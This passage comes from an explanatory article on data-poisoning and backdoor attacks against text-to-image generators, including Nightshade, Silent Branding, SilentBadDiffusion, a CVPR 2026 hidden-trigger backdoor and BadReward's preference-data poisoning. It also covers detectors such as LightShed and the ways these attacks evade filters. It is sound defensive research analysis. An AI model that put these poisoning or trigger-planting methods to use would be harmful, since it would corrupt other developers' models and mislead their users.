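Developers can also use several captioners. Nvidia did this for its generator SANA, choosing among the candidate captions partly by their CLIP scores. Wu and colleagues imitated the method with three captioners and tested it against the adaptive attack. When the choice was as random as the method allows, 38% of captions were wrong, close to the one in three expected if only one captioner made the error. The poisoning still succeeded 60% of the time. When the program always chose the caption with the highest CLIP score, 99% were wrong, because the attacker had raised the false caption's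 score, and the poisoning succeeded 84% of the time.

Using several captioners therefore helps most if the choice between them doesn't depend on a score that the attacker can influence. MONET meets this condition because it splits pictures evenly between two captioners. If the attack fooled only one of them, about half of the altered pictures would get accurate captions, and the attacker would need roughly twice as many pictures to get the same number of working samples.

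Developers could also check captions against information that doesn't come from the captioner's image encoder. *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes separate programs that read any text in a picture and identify named things such as landmarks and brands. Tencent, the developer, compares their results with the caption and discards pairs that disagree. This might catch a photo of the Statue of Liberty with a caption about a cat, but perhaps not a photo of an unknown statue with the same caption. A developer could catch the
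 second photo by comparing the caption with the original web text, if that text describes a statue. Z-Image's captioner already receives information that came with the picture, to help it name people and places. An attacker could avoid this check by posting the picture without a description.

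## 2025: detectors trained to find and remove the perturbations

The filters that missed more than half of Nightshade's samples were general checks for bad captions or unusual pictures. A developer worried about Nightshade in particular can instead train a detector on its output. Foerster and colleagues did this with LightShed, which found 99.98% of Nightshade's pictures in their tests and flagged no clean ones.

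### Training data from the tool itself

Nightshade is a free program, so a developer can run it on 10,000 clean photos and get an altered copy of each. Subtracting the original from the copy gives the exact perturbation for each photo.

With these pairs, finding perturbations becomes an ordinary supervised learning task. In its simplest form, the developer trains a network $g$ to minimise

$$\lVert g(x+\delta) - \delta \rVert_2^2 + \lVert g(x) \rVert_2^2,$$

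averaged over many pairs. The first term rewards the network for reproducing the perturbation in an altered picture, and the second for producing a blank output when the picture is clean. The developer doesn't need to know how Nightshade chose the perturbation.

Keeping a tool's source code secret doesn't prevent this, because anyone with the finished program can produce the pairs. A tool for artists has to be public to be useful. An attacker working alone could use a private program, and a detector trained on Nightshade's output might not recognise the results.

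According to the University of Chicago's guide, Nightshade uses the same pretrained models as Glaze and looks for files that Glaze has already installed. Perturbations made by different artists therefore come from the same few networks, which probably makes them easier to learn. The shared models may also help explain why Foerster and colleagues could use a single detector for several tools, including Glaze.

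### Estimating and subtracting the perturbation

Martin and colleagues describe LightShed as an autoencoder whose encoder suppresses the image's content and whose decoder reconstructs the perturbation. It outputs an estimate $\hat\delta$ of the changes when given a dog photo altered by Nightshade, and should output an almost blank map when the photo is clean.

LightShed decides between the two by computing the map's Shannon entropy,

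$$H(\hat\delta) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k ,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the map's values that equal $k$. A completely blank map has an entropy of zero. LightShed flags the picture if the entropy exceeds about 0.07, and a map can reach that level with only about 1% of its values different from zero.

To clean a flagged picture, LightShed subtracts the estimate:

$$x_{\text{clean}} = x_{\text{altered}} - \hat\delta .$$

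An imperfect estimate can still remove most of the perturbation's effect. In the earlier three-pixel example, the perturbation $(0.1, -0.1, 0.1)$ shifted the encoder's output by 0.6. If a detector recovered 80% of each pixel's change, subtracting its estimate would leave a shift of only 0.12. Errors that don't line up with the encoder's gradient would shift the output even less, much like random noise.

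Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed effectively removes Nightshade's poison, and the University of Cambridge describes the cleaned pictures as usable for training again. The strictest check would be to train one model on the cleaned pictures and another on the originals, then compare the dogs they generate, because a picture can look clean while its latent is still slightly wrong, and Nightshade works by adding up many small errors.

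### Three hundred samples in a million

If LightShed missed even one Nightshade picture and still scored 99.98%, the test set contained at least 4,000 such pictures, because one miss in a smaller set would have lowered the rounded score.

If the test also included 4,000 clean pictures and LightShed flagged none of them, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.075%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In a collection of a million clean pictures and 300 Nightshade samples, LightShed would then flag up to 750 clean pictures and almost certainly all 300 poisoned ones. More than a quarter of the flagged pictures would be poisoned, compared with about one in 710 for the alignment filter.

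A developer could check 1,050 pictures by hand or delete them all. The clean-label attack is therefore hard to detect with a filter that compares pictures with captions, but not with a detector trained on the tool that made the poison. LightShed doesn't use captions, so accurate ones don't hide the poison from it.

These figures apply to pictures like those in the test. A web crawl also contains scans, grainy photos and heavily compressed pictures, some of which may resemble altered pictures.

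### Fine noise and coarse noise

Martin and colleagues' experiments give some reason to expect false positives of this kind. They added noise from six sources, including Glaze and Nightshade, to a clean picture through masks of various shapes and strengths. This gave 288 pictures, 48 for each kind of noise. The table converts their detection rates into counts.

| Noise added to the picture | Flagged by LightShed, out of 48 | Average entropy of the estimate |
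|---|---|---|
| Nightshade followed by Glaze | 48 | 2.46 |
| Nightshade | 45 | 1.27 |
| Ordinary random noise | 37 | 2.42 |
| Glaze | 24 | 0.91 |
| Random noise, enlarged twofold | 20 | 0.16 |
| Random noise, enlarged fourfold | 0 | 0.002 |

The masks weakened or hid parts of each perturbation, but Martin and colleagues discuss the rates for Glaze and Nightshade as if they came from ordinary protected pictures. The 45 out of 48 for Nightshade therefore doesn't contradict the 99.98% for complete Nightshade pictures, and the 24 out of 48 for Glaze is weak evidence of how often LightShed finds Glaze in practice.

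LightShed flagged 37 of the 48 pictures with random noise, although no poisoning tool had made the noise. Real camera noise is usually weaker and the test used artificial masks, so the result doesn't estimate the false positive rate on photographs. It suggests that a developer should test the detector on grainy pictures before using it to delete anything.

Enlarging the noise fourfold hid it completely. LightShed had learned the fine patterns that Glaze and Nightshade produce, and coarse blotches fall outside them.

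The study also examined LightShed's response to four versions of each of nine pictures: clean, altered by Glaze, altered by Nightshade, and altered by both. The perturbations caused the strongest reaction in the network's second and third layers, which respond to textures and edges, and hardly any in the deepest layers. This is consistent with LightShed detecting the texture of the perturbation regardless of what the picture shows.

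Both tools add detail that follows the strongest patterns in each picture. In a drawing of a cube, these patterns run in the directions set by its edges and shading. Nightshade also added a distinct excess of very fine detail. The results for gradual changes in brightness across the picture are less clear, because the study's maps show a decrease for the cube while its averaged curves show an increase.

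Such regularities help a detector partly predict the perturbation from the picture. A new tool could use coarser patterns to evade the current version of LightShed, but coarse changes may be easier for people to see, and nobody has shown that they can move a latent as far. LightShed's developers could also run the new tool on clean photos and retrain LightShed on the results.

### Cleaning pictures without a detector

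Someone who wants to copy an artist's style doesn't need LightShed. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested simple processing against Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, a tool meant to stop people from training models on photos of a particular person. It did not test Nightshade.

They tried to remove the protection from 18 pictures by each of ten artists, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on those pictures. Five people compared each picture from this model with one from a model trained on the artist's unprotected work. People should prefer the picture from the first model 50% of the time if the protection had no remaining effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

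The most effective method, noisy upscaling, adds random noise to the protected picture and then runs it through an upscaler, a diffusion model that enlarges pictures. The upscaler was trained on noisy pictures, so it removes the added noise and much of the perturbation. Glaze's developers had tested a similar method that used JPEG compression instead of noise, but the upscaler magnified the compression's defects. With noisy upscaling, the median preference rate was above 40% for all three tools.

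Glaze 1.1.1 gave weak protection even when nobody tried to remove it. With a standard fine-tuning program, people preferred the pictures from the model trained on protected art 30% of the time, while Glaze's own evaluation implied at most 10%. The two tests differed mainly in the software library, the model and the training settings, none of which an artist can control.

Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, simplified removal further by giving protected pictures to general image-editing models with a prompt such as "Denoise this image". This method needs no matched pairs or knowledge of the protection tool, so keeping the tool private wouldn't stop it.

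In one test, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist. CLIP listed Van Gogh among its three best guesses for the style of 1.3% of the generated pictures. When they cleaned the paintings with FLUX first, the figure rose to 74.6%, although Van Gogh was the first guess for only 4.1%. Their method also did better than LightShed in a separate user study on Mist.

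These results probably carry over to Nightshade in part, because its perturbations also depend on fine detail. But someone copying a style has a few dozen pictures, knows that they may be protected, and wants those particular pictures, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model has hundreds of millions and doesn't know which ones to clean. Running a diffusion model on all of them would be slow and would also damage the clean ones. A detector solves this problem by picking out the few perturbed pictures, which the developer can then delete with little loss.

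### Replies from the tools' developers

The Glaze team confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. They argued that the method destroys part of the artwork, since the upscaler replaces many of the original pixels with estimates. In their tests, faces and textured art suffered most, while smooth, flat styles were easier to clean. They later added results from Hönig and colleagues' own code, which produced better pictures than the Glaze team's reconstruction.

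Glaze's developers released Glaze 2.1 with changes to resist the attack. They compared their work to antivirus software, which is useful even though attackers keep finding ways around it, and said artists would update their tools and protect their pictures again.

Hönig and colleagues had already objected that an update can't protect copies that others have downloaded or archived. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026), an analysis of editing attacks, makes the same point about the loss of control after publication. The objection is strong for style protection, because a forger needs only a few badly protected pictures. It matters less for poisoning, because old pictures that no longer work only add to the clean data, and new poison can still have an effect if enough of it gets through.

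Nightshade doesn't seem to have had such an update. As of May 2026, the newest version on the download page for Nightshade (2024) was 1.0.2, which fixed a fault on Mac computers in April 2024, more than a year before LightShed was published. The Glaze website offers version 2.2, which supports newer graphics cards. The download page also advises artists to apply Nightshade first and then Glaze, a combination that LightShed flagged every time in Martin and colleagues' test.

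Nightshade's developers respond to detection differently, arguing that the tool can succeed without corrupting any model. DailyAI quotes them as saying that its goal is "to increase the cost of training on unlicensed data", so that companies find it worthwhile to license pictures instead. HubSpot's *Poisoning your enemies is generally frowned upon* adds that if avoiding poisoned pictures is cheaper than cleaning them, a detectable perturbation works as a "do not scrape" flag.

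This is plausible for a developer with hundreds of millions of other pictures, who loses almost nothing by deleting a few thousand. It is much less plausible for someone who wants a particular artist's work, since LightShed can clean a picture with one pass through a network and a subtraction. The flag also depends on developers believing that the perturbation could harm their model. If they came to trust the cleaning, they could ignore the artist's wishes and train on the picture anyway.

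The guide's advice not to label pictures as "Nightshaded" doesn't fit the idea of a flag very well, because an artist who only wanted companies to leave a picture out would have good reason to label it. The advice makes sense if the aim is to get poison into the training data and the cost to developers comes from the risk that some will get in.

Foerster and colleagues share their code only on request and only for research, according to the LightShed project page, so for now a company would have to build its own detector. That would take a modest amount of work, and the company could make the training data with the free program.

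### Millions of downloads

The LightShed project page puts the combined downloads of Glaze and Nightshade at over 8.8 million. This figure shows strong interest among artists, but it doesn't measure how many poisoned pictures are online. It also includes downloads of Glaze, which doesn't poison general-purpose models.

The Chicago guide warns that making the pictures on a computer without a suitable graphics card can take five hours instead of 20 minutes if other large programs are running. It also explains that the attack is strongest when Nightshade changes all pictures of a subject in the same way, for example by making every car resemble a cow to the model, so artists who draw different subjects add little to each other's effect.

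As of March 2026, there seems to be no published evidence that Nightshade has damaged a commercial image generator. All known successes are in models that researchers poisoned themselves, with known numbers of samples.

If poisoning made a new version of a popular generator draw cows when people asked for cars, users would notice and could compare it with the previous version. A weaker effect could pass for an ordinary flaw. A developer who found the problem before release could also go back to an earlier version without telling anyone, and companies rarely publish enough about their training data for outsiders to check for poisoning.

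There also seems to be no public evidence on the cost that Nightshade's developers hoped to impose. That cost would show up in what companies spend on detectors, the number of pictures they discard, or the licences they buy because they no longer trust the open web. Companies have many other reasons to filter and license pictures, including copyright lawsuits, so these figures would not isolate the effect of poisoning.

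## 2025 and 2026: accurate captions with logos, hidden triggers and preference data

LightShed detects the texture that Nightshade leaves in a picture. It would not flag a picture without that texture, such as one of a backpack with a company's logo painted on it. But if enough training pictures contain the logo and their captions don't mention it, a generator starts adding the logo to pictures of all kinds.

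Wu and colleagues claim that clean-label attacks require white-box access. This fits attacks like Nightshade, which depend on a false latent. An attacker may not need a false latent for goals other than replacing one concept with another, such as dogs with cats.

### A toy that no caption mentions

In a small initial experiment, Jang and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL on pictures of the same toy in many places and styles, with captions that didn't describe the toy. When they prompted the model for "a cozy campfire scene" and other ordinary subjects, the toy appeared in all the pictures.

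The training loss explains why repetition is enough. A denoiser with the lowest possible loss generates pictures in the same proportions as the training data for each caption. Suppose a share $q$ of the training pictures contain a logo, and the captions give no hint of which ones. Then for every caption $y$,

$$P(\text{logo} \mid y) = q .$$

No word predicts the logo, so the model learns it as a feature of pictures in general rather than associating it with a particular word. In the toy experiment, $q$ was 1.

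The Silent Branding attack uses this effect to advertise. An attacker adds a logo to the pictures in a shared fine-tuning dataset, leaves the captions unchanged and uploads the result. To make the logo look natural, the attacker trains a copy of SDXL to draw it, uses that model to find a plausible place for it in each picture, and repaints only that place in the picture's style.

Jang and colleagues tested eight invented logos on two datasets: a subset of a large collection of Midjourney pictures and a set of tarot cards for teaching a model their style. They fine-tuned SDXL with LoRA and prompted it for new subjects. The table gives the share of generated pictures in which a detection program found the logo.

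| Training pictures with the logo | Midjourney pictures | Tarot cards |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% |

In every case, the logo appeared in generated pictures 40–57% as often as in the training data. Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker could buy 0.01% of a web-scale collection. If the same ratio held for such a small share, the logo would appear in about one generated picture in 20,000. The attack therefore threatens people who fine-tune on a shared dataset much more than it threatens the developer of a large model.

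An attacker can succeed with fewer poisoned pictures by targeting one subject, as Nightshade does. When Jang and colleagues put the logo only on backpacks, poisoning 5% of the Midjourney pictures gave a success rate of 48.5%, and poisoning 1% gave 8.5%.

The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the victim's model. Jang and colleagues also poisoned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX. When every training picture contained the logo, it appeared in 24–45% of the pictures these models generated. The attacker needs gradients to train the copy of SDXL that draws the logo, but not gradients through any of the victim's networks. A private image encoder would not prevent the attack, because any encoder that represents a picture accurately also represents the logo.

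### Stealth by omission

Silent Branding makes visible changes to pictures. The average LPIPS difference between a poisoned picture and its original was about 0.1, more than the 0.07 that Nightshade allows. A person who knew which logo to look for could find it. The attack relies on backpacks and mugs often carrying logos, so one more arouses no suspicion.

Jang and colleagues mixed 25 poisoned pictures, all with the same logo, with 25 originals and asked people to mark any that looked manipulated. People marked few of the poisoned ones, though they easily spotted logos pasted in at random. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret pictures, rejected poisoned pictures only slightly more often than people did, and about as often as it wrongly rejected originals. An alignment filter wouldn't help either, because adding the logo changed the CLIP similarity between picture and caption by only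 0.008 on average.

The repeated logo makes the attack detectable. When Jang and colleagues showed GPT-4o several pictures at once and asked about the whole set, it identified the recurring logo and then found it in further pictures. They considered this too expensive for large datasets and left a cheaper version to future work. A developer wouldn't need to check every picture, though, because if a quarter of a dataset carries the same logo, a random sample of 40 pictures should contain about ten copies.

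Silent Branding depends on captions that are accurate but don't mention the logo. If a caption read "a backpack with a round yellow logo", the model would learn to draw the logo mainly when a prompt asked for it. Machine-written captions barely weaken Nightshade, but they might weaken Silent Branding considerably if captioners mention small logos often enough.

Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a second model on pictures generated by a poisoned one, and the second model drew the logo too. The poisoned model otherwise worked normally. Its pictures matched their prompts almost as well as those of a model trained on the original dataset, with a CLIP score of 0.313 compared with 0.314.

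### A copyrighted picture in pieces

An earlier attack, SilentBadDiffusion, also works without gradients through the victim's networks, but it aims to make the model reproduce one particular picture. In *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) imagine a copyright owner who wants to sue a developer. The developer has kept the owner's picture out of the training data, so the owner has to find another way to get the model to produce it.

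Suppose the picture shows a fox in a red coat beside a striped lighthouse. A vision-language model lists the main elements and gives each a descriptive phrase. For each element, a language model writes new captions that contain the phrase, and an image generator creates a new scene around the element cut from the original. One training picture might show the coat on a shop dummy and another the lighthouse in a storm. Each has an accurate caption, and none looks much like the original. Once a text-to-image model has been trained on these pictures, the attacker gives it a prompt that contains all the phrases, and it puts the elements back together in one picture.

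The attack has to meet two conditions:

$$F\big(M(y^*),\, x^*\big) > 0.5, \qquad \max_{x \in D_p} F(x, x^*) < \tau .$$

Here $x^*$ is the copyrighted picture, $y^*$ the prompt with all the phrases, $M$ the trained model, $D_p$ the set of poison pictures, and $F$ a similarity score from a network built to detect copies. The first condition requires the generated picture to be close enough to the original to count as a copy. The second requires every poison picture to be clearly different from the original, and $\tau$ is no higher than the score of the most similar clean picture.

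When poison made up 10% of the data for fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4, the prompt produced a copy of a copyrighted picture 33% of the time for Pokémon drawings and 48% of the time for pictures from Midjourney. Wang and colleagues then added more clean pictures while keeping the poison at an average of 118 samples.

| Clean pictures | Share of data poisoned | Generated pictures that count as copies |
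|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.34% | 25.2% |
| 10,000 | 1.19% | 15.7% |
| 30,000 | 0.40% | 4.6% |
| 60,000 | 0.20% | 1.1% |

They also tried fewer poisoned samples, mixed with 10,000 clean pictures. With 36 samples, or 0.36% of the data, the rate was 3.7%, close to the 4.6% for 118 samples that made up nearly the same share. The share of poison therefore seems to matter more than the number of samples. This agrees with Nightshade's results for single concepts but not with those for backdoors in language models.

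A rate of 1.1% could be enough for this attacker, who can generate a hundred pictures and needs only one good copy. However, 118 samples in a collection of hundreds of millions of pictures would be a share thousands of times smaller than any that worked in these tests.

More capable models were easier to attack. At a 10% poisoning rate, the success rate on Midjourney pictures rose from 18% for Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 48% for version 1.4, and was 45% for version 1.5. These versions share an image encoder, so the encoder doesn't explain the rise. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the later versions being better at combining several elements in one picture.

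The attack's weak point is that the attacker has to write the captions. Buying an expired domain gives no control over them, though Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use this method to change both the pictures and their captions. The attacker would instead have to post new image-caption pairs elsewhere or contribute them to a shared dataset. A developer who rewrites captions would also replace the attacker's phrases. The attack might survive this if the captioner always described the same element in similar words, but the attacker would have to find out what those words were.

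### A synonym and a sentence form

*Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (CVPR 2026) presents what it calls the first clean-label backdoor for text-to-image models. Whether it is the first depends on the definition. Wang and colleagues called SilentBadDiffusion a backdoor in 2024, its pictures match their captions, and *The Alignment Illusion* lists it among clean-label attacks. The newer attack differs in combining a nearly invisible change to the picture with a trigger hidden in ordinary language.

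The trigger has two parts, a synonym and a sentence form. For instance, "The tableware is standing on a shelf" could become "When standing on a shelf, the crockery looks neat". Both captions describe the picture accurately, and a reader would at most find the second a little stiff. According to a summary on the Paper Notes website, a poisoned model draws a handgun when a prompt about tableware contains both parts of the trigger. In another case, it draws a skeleton instead of a person.

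A model could easily learn to react to the synonym alone, and users would then set off the backdoor by accident. The attacker therefore adds unaltered pictures whose captions contain only the synonym or only the sentence form. According to the summary, without these pictures the backdoor often activates when it shouldn't.

On the image side, the attack starts with the latents of a source picture, $z_s$, and a picture of the destination concept, $z_t$, and searches for

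$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert z_s + \delta - z_t \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

The decoder then turns $z_s + \delta$ back into a picture, which goes into the training data. Here $\varepsilon$ limits how much the latent can change, whereas Nightshade's budget limits visible change.

That makes the search very simple. Each latent number appears in its own term of the sum, so the best change can be written down directly:

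$$\delta_k = \min\big(\varepsilon,\, \max(-\varepsilon,\; z_{t,k} - z_{s,k})\big).$$

Every number moves towards the destination by its full distance or by $\varepsilon$, whichever is less. The summary describes a step-by-step gradient search, but the gradients are of a squared distance and don't pass through the encoder. If the summary gives the objective correctly, the attacker must be able to run an encoder and a decoder but doesn't need gradients through either. Nightshade needs slightly more access than this, although in practice someone who can run both networks usually has their weights.

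The same formula makes the attack's success hard to explain. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough that the change is nearly invisible, the poisoned latent stays close to that of the tableware. A model that learned perfectly from such latents would draw slightly distorted tableware when given the trigger, just as a pixel-space model trained on Nightshade samples should draw slightly distorted dogs. Yet the CVPR paper reports high success. Either the summary leaves out part of the method, or training amplifies a small but consistent shift. A useful check would be to train on the poisoned pairs with $\delta$ removed, and then with random changes of the same size.

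The reported tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its own encoder, so they don't show whether the poison transfers to other models. It would probably work on the other Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 models, which share the encoder.

The trigger limits the attack more than the encoder does. Recaptioning the pictures would remove the chosen combination of synonym and sentence form from the training data. The pictures would keep their altered latents, but nothing in the new captions would distinguish them from other pictures of tableware. The attack therefore suits datasets that people download with their captions and train on unchanged.

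The paper also reports that the attack evades commercial content filters. This is expected if the filter checks the training pictures, since a picture of tableware contains nothing prohibited. A filter that checks the generated pictures could still catch the handgun.

### Pictures that annotators choose between

Many developers now tune a finished generator on human preferences. Annotators choose the better of two pictures for the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to produce pictures like those they chose. *The Alignment Illusion* surveys 14 generators released since mid-2023 and finds no report of preference tuning before May 2025, but every model with a public technical report since August 2025 used it.

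Preference tuning can weaken earlier poisoning. In one demonstration, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 to draw Donald Trump when prompted for a joker, then tuned it on varied joker prompts with an unpoisoned reward. The false association gradually faded. This was a favourable case for repair because the tuning prompts used the poisoned word. A developer who didn't know the word would probably include few prompts about it.

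The paper's own attack, BadReward, poisons the preference data. Suppose the attacker wants a model to add glasses whenever a prompt mentions an old person. In one common method, the developer first trains a reward model $r$, which scores how well people would like a picture $x$ for a prompt $p$. Its loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(p, x_w) - r(p, x_l)\big)\big],$$

where $x_w$ is the picture the annotators chose, $x_l$ is the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns the difference in scores into a probability. The loss falls as the chosen picture's score rises above the other's. If the chosen pictures of old people nearly always have glasses, the reward model learns to reward glasses.

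A reward model usually gets its image features from a frozen public encoder such as CLIP, and BadReward exploits this with feature collision. For example, the attacker perturbs a picture of an old man without glasses until its features in that encoder resemble those of a man with glasses, then submits it for annotation alongside a visibly worse picture. Annotators see no glasses in either picture and honestly prefer the better one. The reward model, however, receives the features of a man with glasses and learns to favor them.

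The generator trains on pictures it produces itself, never on the altered picture. The reward model scores these pictures, and training favours those with high scores. The paper tests a version called GRPO, in which the generator produces several pictures for each prompt and learns from how their scores compare. The poisoning doesn't involve the generator's own image encoder, so keeping that encoder private shouldn't protect the generator. It matters instead whether the attacker knows the reward model's encoder.

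Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), has no reward model and trains the generator directly on preference pairs. The perturbation then has to work on the generator's image encoder, as Nightshade's does.

### Results with white-box access

In the main experiments, 2% of the preference pairs contained perturbed pictures, with pixel changes of at most 8 out of 255. The attacker had white-box access to the relevant encoder. The table gives the share of generated pictures that contained what the attacker wanted, as determined by a vote among three vision-language models.

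| Word in the prompt | What the attacker wants added | SDXL, clean | SDXL, DPO | SDXL, GRPO | SD 3.5, clean | SD 3.5, DPO | SD 3.5, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "old" | Glasses | 27% | 97% | 84% | 8% | 92% | 88% |
| "fruit" | Strawberries | 9% | 79% | 86% | 6% | 97% | 90% |
| "CEO" | Baldness | 5% | 54% | 63% | 9% | 92% | 65% |
| "accident" | Blood | 3% | 52% | 61% | 5% | 41% | 93% |
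| "attractive" | Black skin | 2% | 88% | 52% | 2% | 88% | 68% |
| "cat" | Anime style | 4% | 83% | 53% | 0% | 16% | 2% |

The attack largely failed to make Stable Diffusion 3.5 draw anime cats. The researchers attribute this to the model hardly ever drawing flat, cartoon-like cats. GRPO can only reinforce what a generator already sometimes produces, so a high reward for anime cats has no effect if none appear. Preference poisoning is therefore better suited to exaggerating an existing tendency than to teaching something new.

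The paper compares BadReward with Nightshade and B², another attack on fine-tuning data. BadReward beat the stronger of these two attacks in seven of 12 cases and tied in one. But that count uses the better of BadReward's DPO and GRPO results in each case, and an attacker can't choose which method the developer uses. When the two methods are counted separately, BadReward won eight of 24 comparisons.

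In the baseline tests, Nightshade reached 52–94% on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has a newer encoder than the models in the Nightshade paper. These figures are uncertain evidence for clean-label poison, however, because the newer paper says the pictures in the fine-tuning attacks directly contain the concept the attacker wants, which doesn't fit Nightshade's usual samples.

Poisoned pairs were hard to detect statistically. Six detectors, set to flag 1% of clean pairs, each found less than 7% of the poisoned ones. When set to flag 5% of clean pairs, the best found 24%. Filters on the finished pictures helped only with blood, because they screen for unsafe content, which doesn't include glasses or strawberries. One filter cut the share of all generated pictures that showed blood and got through from 62% to 4%, but it rejected three-quarters of all the pictures.

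### What honest annotators chose

The paper also describes a black-box attacker who controls the labels and needs no access to the generator or the reward model. This attacker submits an ordinary picture of an old man with glasses and marks it as preferred to one without. An earlier version of the paper tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SD Turbo with 3% of about 13,000 pairs poisoned. That version's main results seem to come from unaltered pictures, since they match its figures for samples before perturbation.

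On new prompts, these black-box attacks succeeded 6–90% of the time, depending on the goal, the target model and the generator that made the poison pictures, compared with 2–14% for clean models. Making the poison look innocent weakened it, as it did with captions. When the goal was to add glasses and the target was SD Turbo, attacks tested on prompts from the training data succeeded 92–100% of the time with unaltered pictures and 73–83% with perturbed ones.

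A small blind study tested 120 pairs of each kind, with three annotators for each pair. The annotators preferred the perturbed picture to the inferior one in 92% of pairs and flagged only one pair as suspicious. This is more direct evidence on human inspection than the Nightshade paper offers, though these annotators were judging pictures for preference data, not checking captions.

When the better picture was unaltered and openly showed what the attacker wanted, such as glasses, annotators still preferred it in 71% of pairs and flagged none. The paper treats these pairs as requiring control over the labels, but its study suggests that honest annotators would often choose the label the attacker wants. The prompt doesn't rule out glasses, and the other picture is worse.

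An attacker could therefore submit such pairs without controlling the labels or having access to any of the developer's networks. In the study, 85 choices would have favored the attacker and 35 would not, a margin of 50, compared with 100 for the perturbed pictures. As a rough guide, the attacker would need twice as many unaltered pairs as perturbed ones, or fewer if each unaltered pair has a stronger effect. Annotators varied considerably, and one preferred the attacker's picture only 49% of the time, so a model trained on one person's choice per pair might learn much less of the poison. Training a reward model on the annotators' actual choices would test this.

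Every version of BadReward also assumes that outsiders can put pictures in front of a developer's annotators. The researchers state this premise without claiming to have verified it. It may hold for open datasets that collect preferences from the public, but it would fail if a company generated all the pictures for its own annotators.

### When accurate captions need an encoder

Poisoning a model with accurate captions and honest labels doesn't always require white-box access. An attacker needs an encoder when an image has to look like one thing to people and another to a network. Silent Branding and SilentBadDiffusion make the content the model should learn visible in the images, so any encoder will pick it up. This limits their goals, since neither could make a model draw cats for "dog" while a person checking the data saw only dogs.

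The last column of the table refers to the networks the developer uses. An attacker may still train or run other models to make the poison.

| Attack | Goal | Who writes the caption or label | Gradients needed, and through which network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightshade | Replace one concept with another | The attacker, or a captioner | Yes, through the generator's image encoder or a similar one |
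| Silent Branding | Add a logo to ordinary pictures | The original captions stay | No |
| SilentBadDiffusion | Reproduce a copyrighted picture | The attacker | No |
| CVPR 2026 backdoor | Draw something else when a hidden trigger appears | The attacker | Apparently not, but the attacker runs the generator's image encoder and decoder |
| BadReward with a reward model | Add a feature when a prompt contains a chosen word | Annotators, freely | Yes, through the reward model's image encoder |
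| BadReward with DPO | The same | Annotators, freely | Yes, through the generator's image encoder |
| BadReward with unaltered pictures | The same | The attacker, though annotators often agree | No |
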